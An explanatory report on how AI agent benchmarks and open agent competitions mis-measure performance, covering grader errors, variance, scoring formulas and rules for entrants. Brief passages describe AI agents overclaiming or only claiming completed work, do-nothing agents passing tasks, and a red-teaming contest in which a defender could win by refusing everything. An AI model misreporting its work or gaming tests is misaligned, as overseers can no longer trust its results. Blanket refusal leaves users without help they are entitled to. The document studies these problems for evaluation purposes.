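The model can also become unavailable or change, because companies retire models and may alter one without changing its name. Leon and Niroula, at New York University, built the benchmarking system OpenMCP to avoid this problem. Researchers run the model, applications and MCP servers on their own machines, and the system records each step and the hardware use. This keeps the model available but excludes leading models whose developers don't release the weights. It also doesn't guarantee identical runs. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two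 of their three models locally, and their scores still varied.

### Replaying 740 known solutions

Researchers can test an environment without an agent by replaying solutions that have already worked. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* for three benchmarks in which an agent has to make existing software run faster. Each task comes with a reference patch, a code change known to speed up the software. The team replayed all 740 patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. A task counted as valid only if its patch met the benchmark's own standard for a real improvement in all 12 replays.

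| Benchmark | Tasks | Patch faster than the original code in all 12 | Valid in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

Only four patches in GSO and two in SWE-Perf failed to run, so nearly all the losses come from the timings. SWE-Perf's timings were the steadiest of the three, but its typical improvement is close to zero, so even a small fluctuation can erase it. On many of its tasks, a grader would have trouble telling the reference solution from no change, so an agent's score on those tasks can't mean much.

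The GSO result of 39 out of 102 is less damaging than it looks. Passing 12 replays in a row is hard for the same reason that succeeding three times in a row is. If every patch had an independent 92% chance of meeting the standard in each replay, only about 37% would meet it in all 12. GSO also generally requires the code to run at least 1.2 times as fast on every selected test, so a patch that reached 1.19 on one test in one replay would count as invalid. Most GSO patches were still faster than the original code every time. The replays show that many tasks sit near the benchmark's threshold, which matters if a pass depends on it, but they don't show that 63 tasks are useless.

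### Grading the same run again

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 evaluations of one set-up on LiveMCPBench, the benchmark with a large toolset and a language model as grader. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% (55 to 73 of the 95 tasks), one of the widest spreads on record. The mean was 69.4% and the standard deviation 5.4 points.

In each of these evaluations, the agent attempted every task afresh, a language model wrote a new list of criteria for each task, and another model call judged the transcript against that list. The paper's results section and appendix make clear that the spread in scores includes variation in the agent's behavior, although one passage defines it as variation due "solely to evaluation stochasticity". The 18.9-point range is therefore a good measure of how far a published score could move, but it doesn't measure how unreliable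 the grader is.

The number of tasks explains much of the range. If an agent had an independent 69.4% chance of passing each of 95 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points even with a perfect grader. Unequal task difficulty would lower that figure, so the observed 5.4 may mean that something occasionally affected many tasks in the same run, such as an unavailable service or a stricter judge, but 23 runs are too few to be sure. Separating the causes would require regrading one stored set of transcripts many times, first with fixed criteria and then with new ones.

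Other researchers have repeated only the grading, with mixed results:

- *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had a model judge 774 agent runs eight times each, deciding whether the agent had admitted that its work was incomplete. All eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the runs.
- *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had a model choose the better of two chat answers to 50 prompts, ten times each. It was unanimous on 80% of them, and the same chatbot won overall every time.
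- Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used 500 prompts and a different judge. Repeating the grading changed the result on 21.2% of prompts but moved the total by only about one point.

The judges in the last two tests compared chat answers, where many pairs are nearly equal, so their rates may not apply to agents. But the tests show that a total can stay stable while individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. This is harmless for a ranking based on 500 items, but a serious problem for anyone who uses individual verdicts, for example to choose which failures to investigate or which runs to train on.

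The judge's instructions can change scores more than chance does. When Yorke used a version of the prompt that asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the total score fell by about four points. A record that names the judge model but omits its prompt is therefore incomplete.

A judge model can give consistent verdicts on repeat runs and still judge badly. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the small model Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of 14 judges when a comparison was repeated exactly. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 19% of items in one test set and 37% in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly less consistent on exact repeats, but swapping the order changed its verdict on under 4% of items in both sets.

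### Whether the verdict is right

Vaghasiya and colleagues compared graders' verdicts with human judgments on 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks. Three experts examined each run's tool calls, their results and the final state, and resolved disagreements through discussion. The official verdict differed from the experts' on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements |
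|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail (successor to τ-bench) | Final database and required wording | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Function calls and state of a simulator | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model checks claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model writes criteria and judges the run | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

Fixed checks failed mainly because they were too literal. Some compared every field of a record when only a few mattered, or rejected answers that differed only in punctuation. Some accepted only one way of reaching the result. Others had a wrong answer key. In one τ²-Bench task, a customer cancels two flights and asks what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader searched for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Some errors also favored the agent. One agent passed a task without making the returns the customer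 had asked for, much as an agent that does nothing can pass tasks on τ-bench.

Language-model judges applied different criteria from run to run and sometimes gave credit for work that the agent had only claimed to do. Some graded only the final answer, which doesn't show whether the agent used the tools or guessed.

An 18.5% disagreement rate can shift a score by less than 18.5 points, because verdicts that are too harsh offset verdicts that are too lenient. In τ²-Bench, the only benchmark for which the paper reports the direction of the errors, eight verdicts were too harsh and three too lenient, so the errors lowered the score by less than five points. The audit covered only one agent per benchmark, so it can't show whether grading errors favor some agents over others.

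Results from the Tool-Veritas benchmark suggest that grading errors can distort comparisons between models even when the grader usually agrees with experts. The benchmark uses code to check facts, such as whether a file exists, and a language model only to judge qualities such as tone. Its verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 runs (95.5%). All 19 errors were too harsh, and they affected some models more than others. The official count put Claude Sonnet 4.6 eight tasks ahead of GPT-4o-mini, 66 to 58, while the experts' count put it two ahead, 66 to 64.

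In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 published runs of browser and desktop agents that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They concluded that the grader had rejected a successful run in 16 cases (10.7%) and that the task itself was broken in seven (4.7%), while five cases were unclear.

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Success marked as failure | Broken task |
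|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |

One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. On AssistantBench, which uses the live web, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine and a human-verification test from another. If the claim is about research ability, it is reasonable to call the restaurant task broken, but a buyer whose own agents will face the same barriers might prefer to count the result as a failure by the agent.

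The team audited only failures, so its corrections can only raise scores. If an agent passes 40% of tasks and 10.7% of its failures are really successes, correcting them would raise its score to about 46%, but an unknown number of its passes may also be wrong. The figures are also uncertain because the judges disagreed. When two language models and two groups of people separately judged 104 runs, including all the difficult cases, the share of failures they considered unfair ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%.

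Sometimes the disagreement is about what the agent should have done. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a τ²-Bench flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the official solution. The grader marked this as a failure. That grade is wrong if the task is to help the customer, but defensible if the task is to apply the policy as the airline intended. Regrading cannot settle this until the benchmark states which task it means.

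### Adding up the results another way

A ranking can change even when every run and every measurement stays the same. Chen and colleagues compared the eight entries that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent's code is at least as fast as the reference. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the reference's and combines these ratios with a harmonic mean:

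score = N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

Here N is the number of tasks and r is each task's ratio, with a minimum of 0.001. A task that matches the reference adds 1 to the denominator, but one with a very poor result can add 1,000.

Across the eight entries, the ten worst tasks out of 498 accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of that total. One task accounted for a third of Claude Opus 4.5's total. If Opus 4.5 had matched the reference on that task alone, its score would have risen from about 0.23 to 0.34. When the team raised the minimum to 0.5 to limit the effect of any one task, six of the eight entries changed rank, and Opus 4.5 fell from first to third.

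A score that heavily penalizes disasters may suit a company that would deploy every change automatically. An engineer who reviews each change first would learn more from the number of tasks the agent did well. If the publisher releases results for each task, either can calculate the score they need.

### What a rerun needs on record

Dong and colleagues ask publishers to disclose the software versions and release complete transcripts, including screenshots. The screenshots matter. Without them, the two model reviewers in the audit found only 8 and 6 wrongly failed runs, compared with 14 and 10 when they had them. Together with the other failures above, this suggests a fairly long record:

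| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, reasoning setting, temperature, output limit |
| Harness | Version, prompts, tools, retries, handling of long contexts |
| Environment | Benchmark version, system image, package and server versions, starting data |
| Resources | Processor type, guaranteed and maximum memory, time and call limits, number of tasks run at once |
| Access | Network rules, sites the agent contacted, date and time |
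| Grader | Code or judge model, its prompt, any criteria it wrote, answer key, formula for the total |
| Results | Every attempt at every task, including crashes, with transcripts and final states |

A benchmark's version number can show which old results are still usable. Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used three-part version numbers. When the first part changes, agents must be run again, for instance because tasks or time limits changed. When the second part changes, existing runs need only regrading, and when the third changes, scores stay as they are. Pinning a package to a specific version counts as a third-part change, but old scores remain valid only if the package version in earlier runs behaved the same way.

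Some benchmark updates require running agents again as well as regrading them. In April 2026, Scale changed the judge for MCP-Atlas, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. A new judge can grade old transcripts, but an agent that stopped at turn 20 has to run again to show what it would have done next. Scale rescored every model on the leaderboard, so scores from before and after that month shouldn't be compared.

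With a full record, someone else can try to repeat a run exactly. This may be impossible for a hosted model, and even a local model's output can diverge from the original after a few words. An exact repeat would also reproduce the set-up's mistakes. For example, a frozen copy of the τ²-Bench flight task would reject $708 every time.

Reproducing a conclusion is a different test, in which evaluators deliberately change things that shouldn't matter. A claim that a patch makes a program faster should hold on another type of processor. A claim that one agent is better than another at command-line work should hold across new runs and repaired tasks, even if both scores change. When Terminal-Bench 2.0 was repaired, many of the exact scores changed, but most of the ranking stayed the same. Claims about agents close together on the leaderboard were the least secure.

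Publishers with limited storage or staff should prioritize complete transcripts and final states, because others can still regrade them after a provider retires the model.

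## Competitions in which entrants bring their own agents

In an open competition, the entrants choose the model, write the harness and often run the agent on their own machines, so the organisers may know very little about what produced a score. Their results are still useful evidence because open competitions attract hundreds of agents built to do well, far more than one research team could build.

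### One interface for every agent

AgentBeats is a platform for testing agents from many developers. In *AgentBeats*, Liu, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue that most benchmarks have a fixed harness designed for comparing language models. Such a harness makes it easy to switch models but hard to test an agent that works in its own way, such as by dividing a task among several models. According to the platform's documentation, a company may have to adapt its agent ten times to enter ten benchmarks, and these changes can make the tested agent less like the one its customers use.

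Their alternative turns the benchmark into an agent too. A judge agent holds the environment, issues the tasks, collects the results and calculates the score. It exchanges messages with the entrant's agent through Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents from different developers. MCP provides access to tools. In the bus task, the judge agent would send the question through A2A and offer the rules and the departure table through MCP. The entrant's agent would fetch what it needed and return "Birch, 15.0%" through A2A.

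To enter, a developer packages the agent as a container image and registers it. The developer then fills in a scenario file with the names of the two agents, options such as the number of tasks, and references to the API keys for model calls. Uploading this file starts both containers in a clean environment on GitHub. According to the AgentBeats tutorial, the scores appear on the leaderboard only after the benchmark's author accepts them.

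*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses the same approach and describes its main benefit as saved work, since a developer who adds A2A to an agent once can then enter it in many assessments. Benchmark authors can also change a judge agent without breaking the agents that connect to it, so each result needs to include the judge's version number.

Liu and colleagues define five operating modes to suit different constraints on openness, privacy and reproducibility, which can conflict. If a developer publishes the agent's container, other people can rerun it. If the developer keeps the agent on a private server and lets the judge contact it there, the code stays secret, but nobody else can confirm which version answered. Test data can also be confidential. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026), a separate project on cyber defence, lets a company test an agent on its own confidential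 data, using judge models that run inside the company, and keeps these results out of public comparisons.

### The AgentBeats competition

Berkeley RDI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, ran an open competition on the platform in two phases. Teams first built benchmarks as judge agents, then built agents to compete on the benchmarks the organisers selected. More than 1,300 teams had joined by February 2026, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). Liu and colleagues count 298 judge agents in 12 categories and 467 subject agents (the agents under test) over five months.

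These numbers are good evidence that developers can fit many kinds of benchmark and agent to the same interface, but not that the scores are valid, because a judge agent can have the same faults as any other benchmark. For example, it might pass an agent that does nothing, or leave the answers where the agent can find them.

Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled case study of coding agents. Its scores agreed with published results, and it added direct comparisons between agents that had been missing from the public record. The agreement suggests that the new interface doesn't distort scores much, at least for coding. But the new scores would also share any faults in the published ones, such as credit for copied fixes. Because the researchers controlled the case study, it can't show whether the 467 agents in the open competition had similar resources.

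In the last round, the organisers tried to discourage agents built for a single test. A team had to enter at least five benchmarks from at least three categories, and Berkeley RDI announced that judges would consider generality, cost and technical quality as well as scores. The organisers wanted entries without "benchmark-specific hardcoding or special-case lookup tables", of the kind built into the web agent STeP. This rule is sensible, but someone has to inspect the code to check whether an entrant followed it, because a score can't show this.

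### What a shared interface leaves unequal

Zhu and colleagues also object to incompatible benchmarks, but they want one harness for every model. Their framework is suited to comparing models and AgentBeats to comparing whole agents.

Adding A2A to MCP standardises only the messages, even for whole agents. The answer "Birch, 15.0%" looks the same whether the agent made one cheap model call or a thousand expensive ones. The agent may have used a private database, or a person may have typed the answer. Running the agent in a container doesn't rule out either possibility if the container can contact outside services, which it must to use a hosted model.

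The problem of private tools is especially clear with commercial agents. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with files on personal computers, includes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent Mode alongside agents in a controlled environment. OpenAI manages the product's tools and how it carries out tasks, so *HippoCamp* warns that the comparison can't be fully standardised. It includes the product as a practical reference point, which is reasonable as long as readers don't attribute differences in performance to the model.

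Costs are also hard to compare. The operator of one live arena explains in *Beyond Static Benchmarks* that it can estimate an entrant's spending from public prices but can't observe the true cost. Some entrants pay a fixed subscription, some have free credits, and some run models on computers they already own. Two agents with the same estimated cost may therefore have cost their owners very different amounts.

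Entrants can also gain an advantage by making repeated attempts. The sample leaderboard in the AgentBeats tutorial displays each agent's best run, and the tutorial's sample test has only three tasks. An agent that solves each task half the time has a 12.5% chance of a perfect score in a single run. If it makes ten independent runs and the benchmark's author accepts them all, it has a 74% chance of at least one perfect score. Benchmark authors can set a different rule for their own leaderboards, such as counting only the first run or averaging all runs.

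Lambda, a cloud computing company, ran a contest in which attacking agents tried to manipulate a model into harmful behavior and defending agents tried to prevent this while remaining helpful. Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane* reports about 100,000 battles among 22 teams, which made 574 submissions. One track of the contest had much stricter controls.

Lambda ran all the code itself. Every agent used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, and could call it at most four times per response. A separate program counted the calls so that an agent couldn't reset the counter. Agents could download software packages but had no general internet access. Lambda also cleared the defender's memory after every request, because a defender that had recognised one attack could otherwise have blocked everything that followed.

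Because the model was fixed, the results are better evidence about the teams' software and prompts than about which model is best. Lambda's organisers counted a defender's score only after checking that it still helped with harmless requests. Otherwise, a defender could have won by refusing every request, which would make it impossible to manipulate but useless, like the do-nothing agent that passes tasks on τ-bench.

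### An exam that agents take themselves

Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science competitions, has tried a much lighter approach. *Agentic Evaluations at Scale*, a talk by Kang and Aaron (2026), describes Kaggle's experimental exam for the agents people use at home. The owner pastes a one-line prompt into the agent, which then registers and takes the exam without further help.

Under Kaggle's instructions, an agent registers with a name, its model and its harness, and doesn't need a Kaggle account. The server returns a secret key, which the agent uses to start the exam. The agent then has 30 minutes to answer 16 questions and send all its answers in one request. Kaggle warns that an answer in the wrong format may count as wrong even if the reasoning is correct, so the score partly measures how well the agent follows instructions.

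More than 500 agents took the exam in its first week. After Kaggle posted about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Kang and Aaron's team saw agents sharing their results, and a person or an agent had produced a preparation course. Such a course could make the scores more valid if it reduced careless errors by teaching agents to follow the answer format, but the scores would be nearly worthless as evidence of ability if it gave agents the questions and answers.

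The exam also can't establish who an entrant is. Each agent declares its own model and harness, and nothing in its submitted answers confirms them. If agents that claim to use one model score higher on average than agents that claim to use another, the claims may be wrong, or the owners of the higher-scoring agents may have built better agents.

An agent can also register again under a new name, leaving its earlier results with the old identity. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly. It will average about 11 out of 16 and has roughly a 10% chance of scoring 14 or more. An owner who registers it ten times and advertises only the best result has about a 65% chance of having a score of at least 14 to show. This assumes that the agent learns nothing between attempts. If questions reappear, the advantage could be larger.

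Outside help is at least as serious a problem. Thirty minutes is enough time for a person to answer many short questions, or for the agent to pass them to a stronger model. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If the agent will always be able to consult the stronger model, its score fairly describes the whole system. But if a person helped only during the exam, the score is weak evidence of how the agent will behave alone.

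Kang suggests that safety exams could one day be a basic check before an agent gets control of someone's inbox or shopping account. But an owner could have one agent take the exam and give a different agent access, or change the model after the agent passes. For this use, an exam would need some way to confirm that the agent with access is the one that took the test. Kaggle presented the safety exam as a possible direction, and the current exam does not guarantee that the two agents are the same.

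### The compaction dispute

Even established companies can disagree about which system a score describes. Kang and Aaron recount that Kaggle published a benchmark with one AI lab, and a competing lab objected to its own model's results. The competing lab reran the benchmark and published a substantially higher score. According to Kang, the lab had turned on context compaction, a feature of its own interface that Kaggle had left off for every model.

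Compaction shortens the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model doesn't run out of context. Kaggle compared models without compaction, while the competing lab tested its own model with it, as the lab's customers could. Both scores may have been correct. Comparing the lab's new score with the other models' old ones would be a mistake, because those models might also have improved with compaction. The account comes from only one side, so it is better evidence that hidden settings can cause a dispute than of how much compaction helps.

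ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, now reports results with and without such features. Its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple video games whose rules and goals the agent must work out by playing. In the Standard harness, every model has the same minimal interface and can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer, including compaction and a way to preserve the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize labels the two sets of results separately because they measure different things. Reporting both would have resolved most of the dispute at Kaggle, but it roughly doubles the cost of testing a model.

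### Unverified and verified results at ARC Prize

ARC Prize also accepts results from people who build their own agents. To appear on its Unverified leaderboard, an agent must run in the mode described in ARC Prize's *Competition Mode*. The agent can open each game only once, although it can restart a level. All its results go on a single scorecard, which it can't check until the end. Games the agent skips still count towards the total.

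These rules stop an agent from inflating its score by playing only the easy games, restarting a game after a bad opening, or using the score as feedback while it plays. But the limit of one play per game covers only the official run. The public games are open to everyone, so a developer can study them for months before entering an agent to play them officially.

The ARC Prize foundation tested how far such preparation could go by making its own entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness". Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the entry's score on the public games as 95.3% and describes the harness as having the maximum amount of human intelligence built in. A high score can therefore reflect what people had already worked out about the games, even if nobody intervenes during the run.

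Other entries on the same leaderboard range from 5.2% to 100% on these games. Three agents from July 2026 have reported scores of at least 99%, at costs of $400, $654 and $2,986. Two of them reportedly build a working model of each game in code and plan with it, a method that could work on other games. But the scores are self-reported, and high scores on public games can't show how well an agent would do on new ones. In an earlier test with Duke University, reported by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had designed for it and 0% on an unfamiliar game. That test covered only one model on two games, so it shows a risk but not that the July agents have the same weakness.

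Verification addresses this with hidden games. The foundation selects a few exceptional entries, reviews their code and runs them itself. An entry must be open source, run from a single notebook in under 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000 to run. It can use outside services, but only ones that others can also buy. These conditions rule out secret tools and human help during the run.

ARC Prize also compares the hidden and public scores. For ARC-AGI-3, it accepts a difference of up to 15 percentage points, and expects the hidden score to be higher because the public games are harder. An agent could gain something from practice on the public games and still fall within that margin. This would have little effect on the verified score, which comes from the hidden games. However, the verified score comes from just one run.

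The foundation's prize competition on Kaggle combines Competition Mode with hidden games and strict computing limits. In the first stage, which ended in June 2026, the three winning teams all ran openly available models locally. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the third-placed entrant found that results on the public games poorly predicted results on the competition leaderboard. The competition can identify effective agents under those limits, but its ranking doesn't apply to agents that can use the largest commercial models.

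### Forecasting and the advantage of waiting

In contests about future events, agents can't look up the answers because they don't exist yet. Timing matters more, though, since an agent that forecasts an election the night before has more information than one that forecasts it a month earlier.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a contest based on Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts on whether events will happen. A contract's price is roughly the traders' estimate of the event's probability. Each round has about seven yes-or-no questions. Before a deadline, an agent submits a coded version of its forecasts that other entrants can't read. After the deadline, it reveals the forecasts and the secret value it used to code them, and the system checks that they match the coded version. An agent therefore can't copy its rivals' forecasts or change its own after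 the deadline.

The contest then compares each forecast with the market price at the deadline:

Alpha = (b − x)² − (p − x)²

Here b is the market's probability, p is the agent's, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the market gives an event a 60% chance, the agent gives it 80%, and it happens. The market's squared error is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so the agent scores the difference, 0.12. An agent that copies the market price always scores zero.

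All entrants have the same deadline, but they don't have to forecast at the same time. Suppose a market stands at 60% on Monday, and one agent submits that figure. On Wednesday, news raises the true probability to 80%, and the market price moves with it. A second agent waits until Thursday's deadline and submits 80%. If the true probability is q, an agent's average Alpha is

(b − q)² − (p − q)²

which is −0.04 for the first agent and zero for the second. The first agent may have made an excellent forecast with the information it had. The second may have done nothing except copy the latest price.

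News won't move every market this much, but the gap is twice the average advantage of 0.02 that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov designed the contest to detect. Their reference agent waits until the last ten minutes before the deadline so that its information is fresh. An entrant who doesn't know this, or can't keep an agent running until then, is at a disadvantage. Organisers could reduce the problem by accepting forecasts only shortly before the deadline, though entrants with paid news services would still have an advantage.

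Anyone can register, and the limit of one forecast per round applies to each registered agent. A developer could enter 20 agents with slightly different methods and later advertise the luckiest. The public record would still show the other 19 agents' results, but a buyer might not know that the same developer entered them.

The contest also needs many questions to separate skill from luck. Under Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's assumptions, detecting a true advantage of 0.02 with 80% probability takes about 350 forecasts, or 50 rounds, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400, or 199 rounds. These numbers would be higher if some questions were related, such as several about the same election, because their outcomes wouldn't be independent.

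The paper's results don't yet measure any real model. The introduction attributes the numbers to the live system, but according to the results section, they come from a simulation. The simulated leaderboard includes names such as "claude-opus-4-5" and "gpt-5-2", but these are placeholders for types of forecaster that the researchers invented. The best of them had an average Alpha of 0.0049, too small to distinguish from zero after 50 simulated rounds. The simulation is useful for showing how slowly the contest would separate good forecasters from weak ones.

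### Open and reproducible divisions

The Agency Fund is planning the *Prediction Tournament* to test forecasts of social-science experiments, with a $500,000 prize pool for the pilot. Entrants will receive the plans for randomised trials still under way and predict the effects the researchers will find. The organisers plan to open the tournament in December 2026, take the first forecasts in March 2027 and announce the winners in January 2028.

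The tournament has two divisions with the same scoring rule. The open division allows any approach, and the organisers want it to show how accurate forecasts can be without restrictions. To enter the reproducible division, a team must supply a package that repeats its whole process, from preparing the training data to producing the forecasts. Reproducible entries compete in both divisions. If one won the open division, that would be good evidence that the best result didn't require secret data or private tools.

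A win by an unrestricted entry would be harder to interpret, because the team might have a better model, expert advisers or access to unpublished studies. The best entries in the two divisions would probably come from different teams, so the gap between those entries wouldn't measure the value of these resources.

Some people may already know the results. Anyone in a position to know them early, such as an author of one of the trials, must tell the organisers, who will judge each case separately. The organisers will also remove any study whose results appear before the submission deadline. Teams can later submit new predictions for trials that haven't reported yet, so someone who updates a forecast in October may have heard a conference talk given after March. Scoring the March forecasts separately would keep that advantage out of at least one ranking.

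### Comparing the remedies

The organisers of these contests have used several methods to make results fairer or easier to interpret, but none deals with all the differences between entrants.

| Remedy | Example | What it achieves | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions | Prediction Tournament | Separates unrestricted entries from repeatable ones | Money, data and expertise within a division |
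| Declared harness | ARC Prize's two harness labels | Shows that two scores came from different set-ups | How much of the gap the harness caused |
| Equal deadline | Foresight Arena | Stops changes after the cut-off | When each agent last checked the news |
| Budget | Lambda's limit on model calls | Limits how much each agent can use during the test | Preparation before the test |
| Organiser-run code | ARC Prize verification | Confirms which program ran and that nobody helped it | Human knowledge already in the program |
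| Published transcripts | ARC Prize's replays of games | Lets others check what the agent did | Anything the record leaves out |

Requiring entrants to declare their harness is the easiest remedy and should be the minimum, but in an open contest the organisers often have to take the entrant's word for it. AstaBench's labels for agents with non-standard tools have the same weakness. Transcripts make a false declaration harder to maintain, especially when the organisers record them.

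A competition's budget needs to match what the competition claims to measure. Lambda's limit on calls works because every agent uses the same small model. In a contest with many models, the same limit would favour entrants with the most capable model, and a limit in money, like USACOArena's credits, would favour entrants with cheap models. Organisers also can't enforce a spending limit on an agent that runs on the entrant's own machines.

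Having the organisers run the code is the most effective way to verify an agent's identity and prevent live human help, but it is also the most restrictive. Companies may refuse to hand over a commercial agent, and a small organisation like ARC Prize can't afford to run every entry.

For most open contests, a good compromise would be to let everyone enter under light rules and then rerun the leading agents on new tasks. The rerun would also correct for luck. Suppose 100 equally good agents attempt 100 tasks, and each agent has a 50% chance of solving any given task. The winner would score about 62% on average because it was the luckiest, but the same agent would average 50% on new tasks of equal difficulty. This effect grows with the number of entrants, so organisers who rerun only the winner should publish the second score as the estimate of its ability.
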